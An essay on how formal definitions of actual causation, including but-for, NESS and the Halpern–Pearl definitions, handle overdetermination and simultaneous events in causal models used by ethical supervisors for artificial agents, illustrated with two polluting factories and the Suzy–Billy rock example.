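# Overdetermination and Simultaneous Events in Causal Models for Artificial Agents

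## Actual causation and the two hard cases

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the events that brought it about. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how to define it, and computer scientists have joined them because they want a definition exact enough for a program to apply. An artificial agent that must avoid causing harm, or work out afterwards who caused it, needs a rule for identifying causes from a record of what happened.

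A claim of actual causation concerns a particular event, such as "Waste from the speaker factory left this village without water on Tuesday." A general causal law, such as "Industrial waste makes lake water undrinkable," would hold even in a year when no factory discharged anything. The law alone cannot settle whether the claim is true, since there may be a second factory on the same lake. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2026) describes the task as finding the causes of an observed effect in a given history of events or actions. In its example, one prison guard loads a gun and another shoots an inmate with it, and both acts may count as causes of the death.

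The guards are an easy case because the shooting required both of them. The hard cases are those of overdetermination, where either of two acts would have been enough on its own. In preemption, one act brings about the outcome before the other can. In duplication, both acts bring about the outcome, typically because they happen at the same time.

### Two factories and a village

*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both cases with one story. A village gets its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its water plant can only treat water whose pollution stays below a threshold. An automated agent controls each of two factories by the lake. One factory makes connected speakers for an online shop, and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's waste normally passes through its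 own treatment plant and does no damage, but that plant is out of order. Either factory's waste alone is now enough to bring the lake up to the threshold. Both factories start production, and the villagers lose their drinking water.

To put the story in a form a program can use, Sarmiento and colleagues divide the world into fluents and events. A fluent is a property that can change over time, such as "the lake's pollution is above the threshold". A state gives every fluent exactly one value, true or false, at one point in time. Events change fluents. They are either actions, which an agent chooses, or exogenous events, which occur as soon as their conditions hold. Time runs in whole steps, and the events at one step lead to the state at the next. A fluent that no event changes keeps its value.

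In this scheme, concurrency means that more than one event may occur in the step from one state to the next. The trace is the complete record of a run, listing the states in order and the set of events that occurred at each step.

Four events are enough for the story.

| Event | Kind | When it occurs | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker factory starts | action | its agent chooses to start it | there is speaker waste; local people have jobs |
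| Medicine factory starts | action | its agent chooses to start it | there is medicine waste; doses of medicine are available |
| Discharge | exogenous | there is speaker waste, or there is medicine waste and its treatment plant is out of service | the lake's pollution is above the threshold |
| Water plant fails | exogenous | the lake's pollution is above the threshold | the village has no drinking water |

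The model needs the "or" in the condition for the discharge to represent a second sufficient factor. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) names concurrency and disjunctive preconditions as two features that a model must have to represent overdetermined cases. A disjunctive precondition allows an event to be set off in more than one way.

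The model also omits the quantities in the story. There, the two loads of waste add up to twice the threshold, whereas the model has a single fluent for "above the threshold" and a single discharge event for both factories. This simplification is mostly convenient for asking which factory caused the harm, but it prevents the model from expressing a case in which each factory contributes half of a fatal dose.

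The story has two versions. In the simultaneous version, both factories start at step 0. In the sequential version, the speaker factory starts first and the medicine factory starts a few hours later, which is one step in the model. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the same rules to the sequential version without the speaker factory.

| Step | Simultaneous version | Sequential version | Sequential version without the speaker factory |
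|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both factories start | speaker factory starts | no event |
| 1 | discharge | discharge of speaker waste; medicine factory starts | medicine factory starts |
| 2 | water plant fails | water plant fails; medicine waste reaches a lake already above the threshold | discharge of medicine waste |
| 3 | village has no water | village has no water | water plant fails |
| 4 | village has no water | village has no water | village has no water |

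(Read strictly, the rules make the discharge recur at every later step, since the waste never goes away. The repeats change nothing, and Sarmiento and colleagues leave them out of the trace that they print for the simultaneous version.)

Step 2 of the sequential version shows why an event's actual effects need a separate definition. Someone can press a switch to turn on a light that is already on, but the action does not cause the light to come on. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore count a fluent among an event's actual effects only if the event changed its value. The medicine waste sets off a discharge at step 2, but the speaker waste has already put the lake over the threshold. This discharge has no actual effect on the lake, so no chain of effects leads from the medicine factory to the failure of the water plant.

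In the simultaneous version, removing either factory alone still leaves the village without water from step 3 onward. In the sequential version, removing the medicine factory also makes no difference, but removing the speaker factory delays the loss from step 3 to step 4. How much this delay matters depends on how one describes the harm. Without the speaker factory, it would still be true that the village lost its water, but not that it had no water at step 3.

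### What counts as overdetermination

Sarmiento and colleagues take their definition of overdetermination from the legal scholar Richard Wright. In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Wright says that causation is overdetermined when another factor would have been sufficient to produce the injury if the act in question had been absent, and either the act's effects were "more immediately operative" and preempted those of the other factor, or the effects of the two combined with or duplicated each other to produce the injury jointly.

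The sequential version falls under the first clause. If the speaker factory is the act in question, the medicine factory is the other factor, which would have been sufficient but was forestalled by the speaker waste. Sarmiento and colleagues want a theory of causation to identify only the speaker factory as a cause in this version. The simultaneous version falls under the clause about combined or duplicated effects, and here they want the theory to identify both factories. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, and much of the dispute over formal definitions is about how to derive them from a single rule.

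Wright's definition starts from one specified act, and in a case of preemption that has to be the act whose process ran to the end. If one starts from the medicine factory instead, the speaker factory is another sufficient factor, but nothing preempted its effects or combined with them, so neither clause applies. The definition can therefore describe a situation once somebody knows which process ran to the end, but it gives no method for finding that out.

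In another stock example, two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at the same bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This is preemption again, and Sarmiento and colleagues (2025) treat it as a canonical case of overdetermination.

Other authors use the word differently, which can mislead readers. Many reserve it for duplication. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which concerns moving agents that restrict each other's room to manoeuvre, uses "causal overdetermination" to mean that more than one agent is completely responsible for an outcome. Its example is a bottle that two people hit with rocks simultaneously. The philosopher Hitchcock, whom the 2025 paper on transition systems quotes, likewise distinguishes overdetermination from preemption.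 In this narrow sense, Suzy's throw is not a case of overdetermination.

Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025) use "over-determination" in a third sense in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*. In their example, a candidate needs six votes out of ten and receives seven. They would call it over-determination to say that all seven votes are the cause of the victory, because any six would have been enough. The answer they accept identifies sets of six. For them, over-determination is the fault of including more in a cause than the outcome needed, whereas for Wright it is a feature of the situation. Under their theorem "No Over-Determination", the causes their definition picks out contain no superfluous moves, but a situation can still have several sufficient causes.

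Applying this meaning to the factories would be a mistake. In the simultaneous version, Karimian and colleagues would object to treating both factories together as one cause, since either suffices, but not to listing each as a separate cause. Wright's wide sense is the most useful of the three because it covers both hard cases with one word and leaves "duplication" for the narrower sense.

### Causing a harm and being liable for it

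Two tests for causation recur in the debate. Under the but-for test, which is common in law, an act was a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred without it. On the usual reading of this test, neither factory caused the injury in either version of the story. Wright proposed the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") in response. Under this test, a condition was a cause if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of earlier conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome.

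Wright (2021), the leading advocate of the NESS test, reported in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS analysis and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it. In computer science, however, Sarmiento and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there is still disagreement about the right verdicts in overdetermined cases.

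Some of that disagreement comes from confusing causation with blame. To separate them, Wright divided the question of legal liability for an injury into three inquiries. The first is the tortious-conduct inquiry, into what the defendant did that could make him liable, for instance because it was intentional, negligent or hazardous. The second is the causal inquiry, into whether that conduct actually contributed to the injury. The third is the proximate-cause inquiry, into whether other causes of the injury reduce or cancel the defendant's liability.

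The scheme is not limited to Wright or to American law. Schultz, in *Further Ruminations on Cause-In-Fact*, describes three such criteria for liability in tort, and notes that Swedish lawyers place the questions about intention and negligence under what they call the culpa test. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American casebook, treats the last two inquiries as a descriptive question about whether something caused an injury and a normative question about whether the law should hold someone liable given that it did.

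Wright insists that the causal inquiry must stay purely factual, with all policy choices confined to the other two inquiries. This is partly because people who speak of "the cause" of an accident often mean the cause they think should be held responsible, and a judgment about responsibility is then mistaken for a finding of fact. In 2001 he wrote in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that courts, lawyers, students and academics still confused the empirical question with the normative ones around it. Letting policy into the causal inquiry also makes the reasoning circular. If a court counts the speaker factory as a cause because it thinks the factory ought to pay, it cannot then cite causation as a reason why the factory ought to pay.

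The village example includes many facts that should be kept out of a judgment about actual causation, because they don't affect which waste put the lake over the threshold. Medicines save lives, while speakers are a comfort. Sarmiento and colleagues add that the speaker factory might employ a large part of the village while the medicine factory is fully automated, or that only one factory might have a permit for its discharges. These facts bear on whether starting production was wrong and who should compensate whom.

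The defence that the harm would have happened anyway is harder to separate from causation, because under the but-for test it is a claim about causation. The speaker factory could truthfully offer this defence in the sequential version, since the village would have lost its water one step later. Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, instead treats the defence as a limit on legal responsibility. On his view, the speaker factory caused the loss, but a court may still decide that it owes less because the villagers would soon have been no better off.

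The line between fact and policy is disputed. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes an old disagreement in American jurisprudence over proximate cause. Formalists treat it as the ordinary notion of a cause, which can be investigated descriptively, while legal realists treat it as a disguised question about responsibility. Wright sides with the realists on proximate cause but maintains that there is a separate, factual question of causation beneath it. Sarmiento and colleagues adopt that position for artificial agents and require their own definition of causation to use only the rules of the model and the trace. One can fairly question whether any formal definition can meet this requirement, since whoever writes the rules may build policy judgments into them.

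## Why an agent needs to tell these cases apart

Sarmiento and colleagues want to build an "ethical supervisor", a program inside an artificial agent that checks the agent's possible actions against moral rules. Starting from the content of these rules, they argue that the supervisor needs a definition of actual causation that can handle overdetermination and simultaneous events.

### Moral rules that mention causing

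Computational ethics turns moral principles into programs. Sarmiento and colleagues list nine principles that researchers have already formalised, six of which judge an action by its consequences.

The most demanding of the nine is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas and governs acts with both good and bad effects. It forbids an action if the action is bad in itself, if a bad consequence is a means to a good one, if the agent intends a bad consequence, or if the bad consequences outweigh the good. To check the second condition, a program has to know whether the bad consequence caused the good one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised increasingly strong versions of the doctrine and simulated scenarios that experimenters had used to test whether people follow it.

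Applying Kant's ban on using people merely as means requires a similar check. The consequentialist principles also seem to involve causation, since an action's consequences are what it causes. A code of conduct may require much less causal reasoning. For example, a program can enforce a speed limit from the speedometer reading alone.

### Writing the harm into the action

Sarmiento and colleagues write that, with a few exceptions, the systems that implement these rules have no mechanism for establishing causes. The designers use one of two shortcuts instead, and the trolley problem illustrates both. In it, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person.

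One shortcut is to model the deaths as direct effects of the agent's choice. In the trolley problem, pulling the lever has the effect "the person on the side track dies", and doing nothing has the effect "the five people die". Sarmiento and colleagues attribute this approach to two papers. *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus* (Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues, 2020) models dilemmas from autonomous driving and social robotics. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) applies three ethical theories to trolley-style dilemmas and compares the results.

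The objection to this shortcut is that it makes pulling the lever equivalent to shooting someone. If killing is bad in itself and pulling the lever is killing, the doctrine of double effect forbids it without the program checking whether the death was a means or a side effect, and that distinction is the main reason for having the doctrine.

Bonnemains and colleagues' model is less crude than this suggests. In one of their examples, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a bridge. One function takes the decision to push and returns the event "trolley hits the man". Another takes that event and the current state, and returns a state in which the man is dead and the five people are alive. The modeller states separately whether a decision is good, neutral or bad, so the death doesn't automatically make the decision bad in itself. But the modeller has to specify by hand that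 the push leads to the death, and Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows all the effects of every decision.

Suppose a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the agent diverts the trolley. If "the person dies" is a fixed effect of pulling the lever, the program still attributes the death to the agent. The scheme of Bonnemains and colleagues has a related problem because it defines the effect of an event as the whole state that follows it, including facts the event did not change. The program therefore includes the victim's death among the negative facts when it evaluates the decision to divert.

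### Comparing the first and last states

The other shortcut compares the state of the world at the beginning and the end and credits every change to the agent. Sarmiento and colleagues introduced the hitman as a counterexample to this. Everyone was alive at the beginning and one person is dead at the end, so the agent who pulled the lever gets the blame for the murder the hitman committed.

Recording the first state immediately before the agent acts fixes this only if the hitman fires first, so that the victim is already dead in that state. If he fires while the trolley is rolling towards the side track, the death again falls between the two recorded states. If he fires in the same time step in which the agent pulls the lever, there is no state between the two acts to record. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore say that such errors become unavoidable once other agents can act on the world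 and actions can coincide.

A better fix is to compare the agent's options with one another. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a principle called No New Harm. A plan passes if every harm in its final state either existed at the start or also occurs in the final state of every other available plan. The principle rightly does not count the death of the hitman's victim against pulling the lever, because the victim is dead whichever plan the agent chooses.

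Overdetermination defeats this fix, however. Give the agent a gun, and let it shoot the victim at the same moment as the hitman, with either bullet enough to kill. The victim is still dead at the end of every plan, so No New Harm permits the agent to shoot. (The example in the paper has only one robot and no rival killers, so the problem doesn't come up there.)

Sarmiento and colleagues propose modeling the process instead. Pulling the lever moves the trolley onto the side track, and the trolley then hits whoever is there. If that person is already dead, no killing follows. But the lever's own effects no longer include anyone's death, so when someone is killed, the program needs a definition of causation to connect the death to the lever.

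They add that designers have avoided simultaneous events to prevent overdetermination. Banning simultaneous events excludes most cases of duplication, but preemption can still arise when events occur one at a time.

### Choosing, judging and repairing

Sarmiento and colleagues mostly consider using causal verdicts to assess whether actions are permissible. It helps to separate three uses of these verdicts, because they have different requirements.

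An agent choosing an act has to predict what will happen under each option, so simultaneous events matter whenever others act at the same time. If two cars enter a junction in the same step, a model that lets only one of them move at a time may never predict the collision. Overdetermination matters only if the agent's decision rule depends on what its act would cause, and not just on what the world would be like afterwards.

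Someone judging a past act already knows the outcome and wants to know who brought it about. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, built a model for assigning responsibility to agents for their own actions and those of others. It first traces chains of events through their preconditions and effects. It then compares the scenario with alternatives to answer four more questions:

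- Would the outcome still have come about if the agent had not acted as it did?
- Could anything else have led to it?
- Was it avoidable at all if the agent had not produced it?
- Did the agent make it unavoidable?

Keeping these questions separate from the causal chain is useful in overdetermined cases, because one can then say both that an agent's bullet killed the victim and that the victim would have died anyway. The model of Berreby and colleagues also separates causing a harm from enabling it. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm, while John enables Pat's action. For all such judgments, the record must show whether two acts were simultaneous.

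Repairing a fault requires finding everything that would have been sufficient to cause the failure, because the aim is to stop it from recurring. Suppose a delivery robot halts in the road because its obstacle detector and its battery monitor both mistakenly send a stop command in the same step. An engineer who disables one component at a time will see the robot halt in both trials, and may wrongly conclude that neither component is faulty. If the detector's command had come a step earlier, it alone would have caused the halt, but the engineer would still have to fix the battery monitor as well to prevent another halt.

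### Planning without a verdict on causes

A planner may be able to choose well without judging actual causation, that is, which events caused a particular outcome. In an example from Limarga and colleagues, a robot in a burning building full of employees can extinguish the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in various orders. If the score counts only uninjured employees, their utilitarian rule selects the five plans that begin with evacuation. If safety comes first and damage to the building second, the rule selects two plans. In both, the robot evacuates everyone and then puts out the fire, and in one it also calls the fire department at the end. The robot needs general causal laws to predict the results of each plan, but it does not need to judge actual causation.

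I think this objection succeeds against part of the argument.

An agent that only ranks final states does not need to identify actual causes, although Sarmiento and colleagues say that causality is obviously important for consequentialist rules.

The doctrine of double effect, however, depends on how a result comes about. Limarga and colleagues prove that all five of their principles satisfy what they call Consequential Equivalence, which means that if two plans lead to the same final state, both are permissible or neither is. No principle with this property can forbid killing someone as a means while permitting the same death as a side effect, if the final states are identical.

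A planner can go wrong by using the test for means in Bonnemains and colleagues, which treats a bad fact as a means to a good one if the bad fact leads to the good one in all possible futures. Read as an ordinary formula of temporal logic, this test is too easy to pass when the good fact was going to hold anyway. Suppose an emergency brake is certain to stop the trolley before it reaches the five people. They survive in every future, so any earlier death counts as a means to their survival, even one unrelated to the trolley.

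### Acts that make no difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm is overdetermined. On this view, a judge cannot conclude that an act was not wrong just because the harm would have happened anyway. Parfit also rejected the idea that each participant is responsible for a fixed share of the total harm.

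Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, describes the two cases Parfit mainly relied on. In one, X and Y shoot a man at the same time, and either shot alone would have killed him. In the other, X does something that will kill the man, but Y kills him just before it takes full effect. In both cases, the man would still have died if only one of them had refrained. Parfit therefore looked for the smallest set of acts such that the man would not have been harmed if nobody had performed any of them. An act can be wrong because it belongs to that set.

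This rule requires a model of overdetermination, but the model doesn't have to distinguish preemption from duplication. In both cases the set contains X's and Y's acts, although in preemption only Y's act kills the man. A judge therefore can't determine from the set alone who killed him.

Philosophers disagreed about what the rule commits one to. As Petersson reports, Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists have no reason to give up the view Parfit called a mistake. Ben Eggleston defended Parfit's rejection of that view, but thought the rejection committed Parfit to the moral importance of mere participation in a group. Petersson denies this. An act can be causally related to a harm without making a difference to whether the harm occurs, and he thinks we pick out the members of Parfit's sets by their tendency to cause the harm. It is hard to see how someone participated in pollution or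 the loss of fish stocks unless their act was causally connected to the result. This is a good reason to want a causal test other than the but-for test, but a weaker reason to want a test of actual causation, since a preempted act presumably had a tendency to cause the harm too.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he says of the effects of what people do together that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He relies instead on a distinction between objective and subjective rightness. The objectively right act is the one the agent ought to do given all the relevant facts, and the subjectively right act is the one it ought to do given what it has reason to believe. For a consequentialist, the subjectively right act is the one with the greatest expected goodness.

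In Parfit's example, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts of a flooded mine, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first or second gate saves all ten if they are in the corresponding shaft and nobody otherwise, so the expected number saved is five. Closing the third gate saves nine in either case. Closing the third gate is the right choice, even though it certainly won't produce the best possible outcome. Parfit held that both choice and blame should follow subjective rightness.

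Weighing expected harm helps in many cases of overdetermination, because an agent can rarely be sure that its act will make no difference. Parfit notes that this would be hard to establish even for the two simultaneous shooters. Suppose X's shot is certain to kill, and X believes there is a one-in-ten chance that Y will miss. By firing, X raises the victim's chance of dying from 90 to 100 per cent, an expected loss of a tenth of a life. That is reason enough not to fire, without considering what X and Y do together. But if X is certain that Y will hit, the expected harm of firing is zero.

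Parfit compares agents in that position to people standing in a flat valley, where neither can reach higher ground by moving alone. Automated agents could end up in the same position by following their rules. If each factory's agent in the village story expects the other to start production, then the loss of water occurs under all of its plans, and No New Harm permits it to start. Both then start production without breaking their rule. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to give the agents a different rule.

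Parfit's later view also weakens one reason for wanting causal verdicts about the past. Berreby and colleagues hold that assigning blame requires some account of the causal relationship between agent and outcome. But if blame depends on what the agent had reason to believe, a would-be killer who misses can deserve as much blame as one who hits. Liability for an injury is harder to separate from causation, because it also depends on Wright's causal inquiry.

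### How common the cases are

Sarmiento and colleagues say that overdetermination is common in reality, and mention pollution, suicide and economic loss. These examples are plausible but don't show how often it occurs, so a designer might still think it too rare to justify a more complicated model. Parfit adds the examples of failing to vote when too few others vote, and walking on the grass when more than enough others do.

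Overdetermination is normal for harms that occur when enough people contribute to them. If a hundred boats are enough to destroy a fishery and a hundred and one go out, no single boat makes the difference. Artificial agents may produce such cases more often than people do, because copies of the same program tend to act alike when given the same inputs. A household robot that works alone may rarely encounter them.

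Simultaneous events are common in models with discrete time steps because all events within one step count as simultaneous, even though two events seldom happen at exactly the same instant. Longer steps make this more frequent.

Allowing simultaneous events adds complexity. Sarmiento and colleagues found that several established languages for describing actions do not allow simultaneous events, while the ones that do also include non-deterministic actions or actions with durations. They wanted simultaneous events without either of these features, so they had to define their own language.

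The case for giving an agent a definition of actual causation is strongest when the agent must obey a rule about causing or using harm, or when someone must decide which of several agents caused a harm. An agent that only ranks outcomes can do without the definition, but if it shares its world with other agents, its model must still allow them to act at the same time.

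## Tests that ask what would have happened otherwise

If one removes either factory from the village story and reruns the rules, the other's waste still puts the lake over the threshold, at most one step later. So under the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss of water in either version. Sarmiento and colleagues expect readers to reject that result.

The test does identify causes further down the chain. Without any discharge, the lake would have stayed below the threshold, so the discharge passes the test, as does the failure of the water plant. Only the two agents' decisions fail the test, and those are what a moral rule has to apply to.

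### HERA

Few ethical-reasoning programs compute causes, but some of those that do use this test. Sarmiento and colleagues cite two papers as examples. A 2017 paper by Lindner and others describes HERA, a software library for machine ethics. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) uses the library to implement Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

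In these models, every action, background fact and consequence is a true-or-false variable, and an equation gives the value of each consequence. The modeller also lists which variables affect which people, for better or worse. One variable is a but-for cause of another if both are true and forcing the first to be false makes the second false. On the narrower of two readings, an action treats a person as a means if it causes something that affects her and that also causes one of the action's goals. On the wider reading, the action only has to cause something that affects her. The rule permits an action if everyone it treats as a means benefits from one of its goals and suffers from none.

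Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their definition fails in cases of preemption. In their example, an agent shoots a man who is about to die because he was poisoned a minute earlier. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death. "He was shot or poisoned" is a but-for cause, but the definition does not allow causes that contain "or". They kept the simple test because it was enough for their own examples.

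The gap changes what the rule permits. Suppose the modeller records only that the man's death affects him. The shot then causes nothing that affects him, so he is not a means on either reading, and the rule permits the shot even if his death is its goal. If the modeller instead records that the shot itself affects him, the wider reading forbids the shot, because every act is a but-for cause of itself. The narrower reading still permits it, because the shot is not a but-for cause of the goal. This remedy also goes back to writing the harm into the action by hand. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) makes a related complaint about the list of who is affected, calling the underlying notion informal and subjective.

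### Dating the harm

Specifying when the harm occurred doesn't fully rescue the but-for test. In the sequential version, "the village had no water at step 3" depends on the speaker factory and not on the medicine factory, which is the verdict most people want. But "the village had no water at step 4" is also true, and it depends on neither factory. In the simultaneous version, specifying the step doesn't help, because removing either factory alone doesn't change when the village loses its water.

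Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, make the same point by extending the story of Suzy and Billy. Joe cannot drink his chocolate cocktail on Tuesday night because the bottle is shattered. If Suzy had not thrown her rock, Billy's would have shattered the bottle, and Joe would have missed his drink at the same time and in the same way. Her throw still seems to be a cause of his disappointment, so an event need not hasten an outcome to be a cause of it.

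Including the time in the description of the harm also makes the test count too many things as causes. Suppose a technician delays the speaker factory by one step, so that both factories start at step 1. The village now loses its water at step 4 instead of step 3, so "the village lost its water at step 4" depends on the technician, who only delayed the loss.

In a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Bennett thought it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl agree, but say that the rain caused there to be a fire in June rather than in May. Their model can represent both claims because its one fire variable has three values (no fire, May, June). The claims are consistent, but a judge still has to decide which one matters, and the answer depends partly on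 whether a delayed fire is the same fire. Halpern and Hitchcock raise that question in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), and also show that using a single variable for both months can make the equations circular. Suppose a camper goes out in June unless the forest burned in May, and his camping starts a June fire. Then his trip and the fire variable depend on each other. Separate variables for May and June remove the circularity.

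### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

The Halpern–Pearl definitions leave the outcome as it is and change the comparison. They use structural equation models, in which the context u fixes whatever the model M leaves unexplained and equations determine the remaining variables in turn. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value. The expression [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold if an intervention set X to x′.

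Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the most recent of three versions. X may be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it satisfies three clauses:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both hold in the actual situation.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. In words, the outcome disappears if one changes X while holding W at the values it actually had.
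- **AC3:** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is still a cause. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

For the rocks, Halpern uses five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). There are three equations:

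- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test in the second row but passes AC2 in the third. Billy's throw can't pass AC2 because, without it, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, whichever variables are held at their actual values. The sequential version of the village story works the same way, with "the medicine waste takes the lake over the threshold" in place of Billy's hit, so the speaker factory is the cause.

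If the rocks arrive together, the equation for Billy's hit loses its last clause and becomes BH = BT. Changing only Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, because Billy's rock hits whether or not BH is held fixed. The same is true of changing only Billy's throw. Changing both throws saves the bottle, and AC3 is satisfied because neither throw passes the test alone. The cause is therefore the pair, and each throw is only part of it. In the village example, the cause is likewise the two factories' starts taken together.

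Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under this version. He sees the distinction as an advantage because the definition now treats two acts that were each sufficient differently from two acts that were both needed.

But treating every part of a cause as a cause would count some strange things as causes. In another of his examples, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. "No poison" and "antidote" form a pair as the two throws do, because either was enough for survival and only changing both would have killed him. The bodyguard is then part of the cause of the survival, although there was no poison to counteract. Most people would credit both throwers but not the bodyguard, even though the equations have the same form in both stories. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and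 Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of what is normal.

### The earlier versions

The original definition, from the 2001 version of *Causes and Explanations*, and the updated definition of 2005 also allow the variables in W to be set to values they did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we can suppose that Billy did not throw. The bottle then shatters only if Suzy throws. In the simultaneous case, the same reasoning applies to each thrower, so each throw is a cause by itself.

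This freedom would also make Billy's throw a cause in the sequential case, so both versions need an additional clause to rule it out. Roughly, with the candidate cause in place and W at its imagined values, the outcome must still occur when we restore any of the other variables to its actual value. If we imagine that Suzy did not throw, but restore the actual fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the test.

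The original clause was still too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it lets one imagine that B shot and C did not. The updated version also requires the death to still occur when one imposes only some of the imagined values. If one imagines only that C did not shoot, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause. The modified version gives the same answer without the extra clause, because it does not let one imagine that B shot.

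Halpern also compares the versions on a pollution case that, unlike the village model, includes quantities. Company A dumps 100 kilograms into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount that kills the fish | Modified version | Original and updated versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 kg | only A is a cause | A is a cause; B is one only if A could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kg |
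| 50 kg | A and B together are the cause | A and B are each a cause |

No definition handles the 80-kilogram row well. Halpern says the law would typically call B a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on how much A could have dumped. He suggests handling the case through degrees of responsibility and blame, which are separate measures built on the definition.

### Where the order of events comes from

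All three versions give the right answer about Suzy only because the modeller wrote "and not SH" into the equation for Billy's hit. With the simpler equation BS = ST or BT, the two children are interchangeable. Halpern and Pearl say that this coarse model cannot distinguish rocks that arrive together from rocks that arrive one after the other. They conclude more generally that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which act was the actual cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

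One can fairly complain that this puts the answer into the model before anyone applies the definition. Halpern and Pearl anticipate the complaint and reply with time indices. Let Tᵢ mean that someone throws at time i, Hᵢ that a rock hits the bottle at time i, and BSᵢ that the bottle is in pieces by then. Two equations hold at every time:

- Hᵢ = Tᵢ and not BSᵢ₋₁
- BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ or Hᵢ

These equations express the general fact that no one can hit an intact bottle after it has shattered, and they give Suzy's throw no special role. If she throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2, the shattering at time 1 prevents a hit at time 2. If we remove her throw and hold H₂ at its actual value of 0, the bottle remains whole.

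Halpern adds that the context can determine who hits first. Each child has a separate throwing variable for each time, and Tᵢ is true if either child throws at time i. The same equations then apply whether or not the throws are simultaneous. If the children throw at different times, Suzy's throw is the cause. If both throw at time 1, the two throws together are the cause.

So adding time indices removes the need for two different models, but the number of variables then grows with the number of agents and steps. The modeller still chooses how long a step lasts, which determines which throws count as simultaneous.

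### Holding a variable against its equation

In the third row of the table of throws, Billy throws, Suzy does not, and nothing is in the way, yet Billy's rock fails to hit. This combination violates the equation for BH. Sarmiento and colleagues object that such interventions need not respect the physical coherence of the world, and so bring something non-factual into what should be a factual inquiry. They quote Halpern, who said of this step in 2018, "I am sort of violating the way the world works." He added that he seemed to need it to get the right answers, and that he and his colleagues had tried many other definitions.

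Every counterfactual test overrides some equation, since removing Suzy's throw already overrides whatever made her throw, so overriding an equation can't be the whole objection. Halpern and Pearl describe the additional interventions as the breakdown of some mechanism, and the modified version of their definition holds variables only at their actual values. But those values did not occur together with the changed cause, and some such combinations give absurd verdicts. For example, an engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Suppose the model has one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right". If we undo the flip but hold "the train went left" at its actual value, which is false, the train takes neither track and never arrives. By this test, flipping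 the switch caused the train's arrival.

Halpern's answer is an extension, developed with Hitchcock, in which a counterfactual situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation in which the switch points left but the train does not go left is less normal than what actually happened, so it doesn't count, and the verdict no longer follows.

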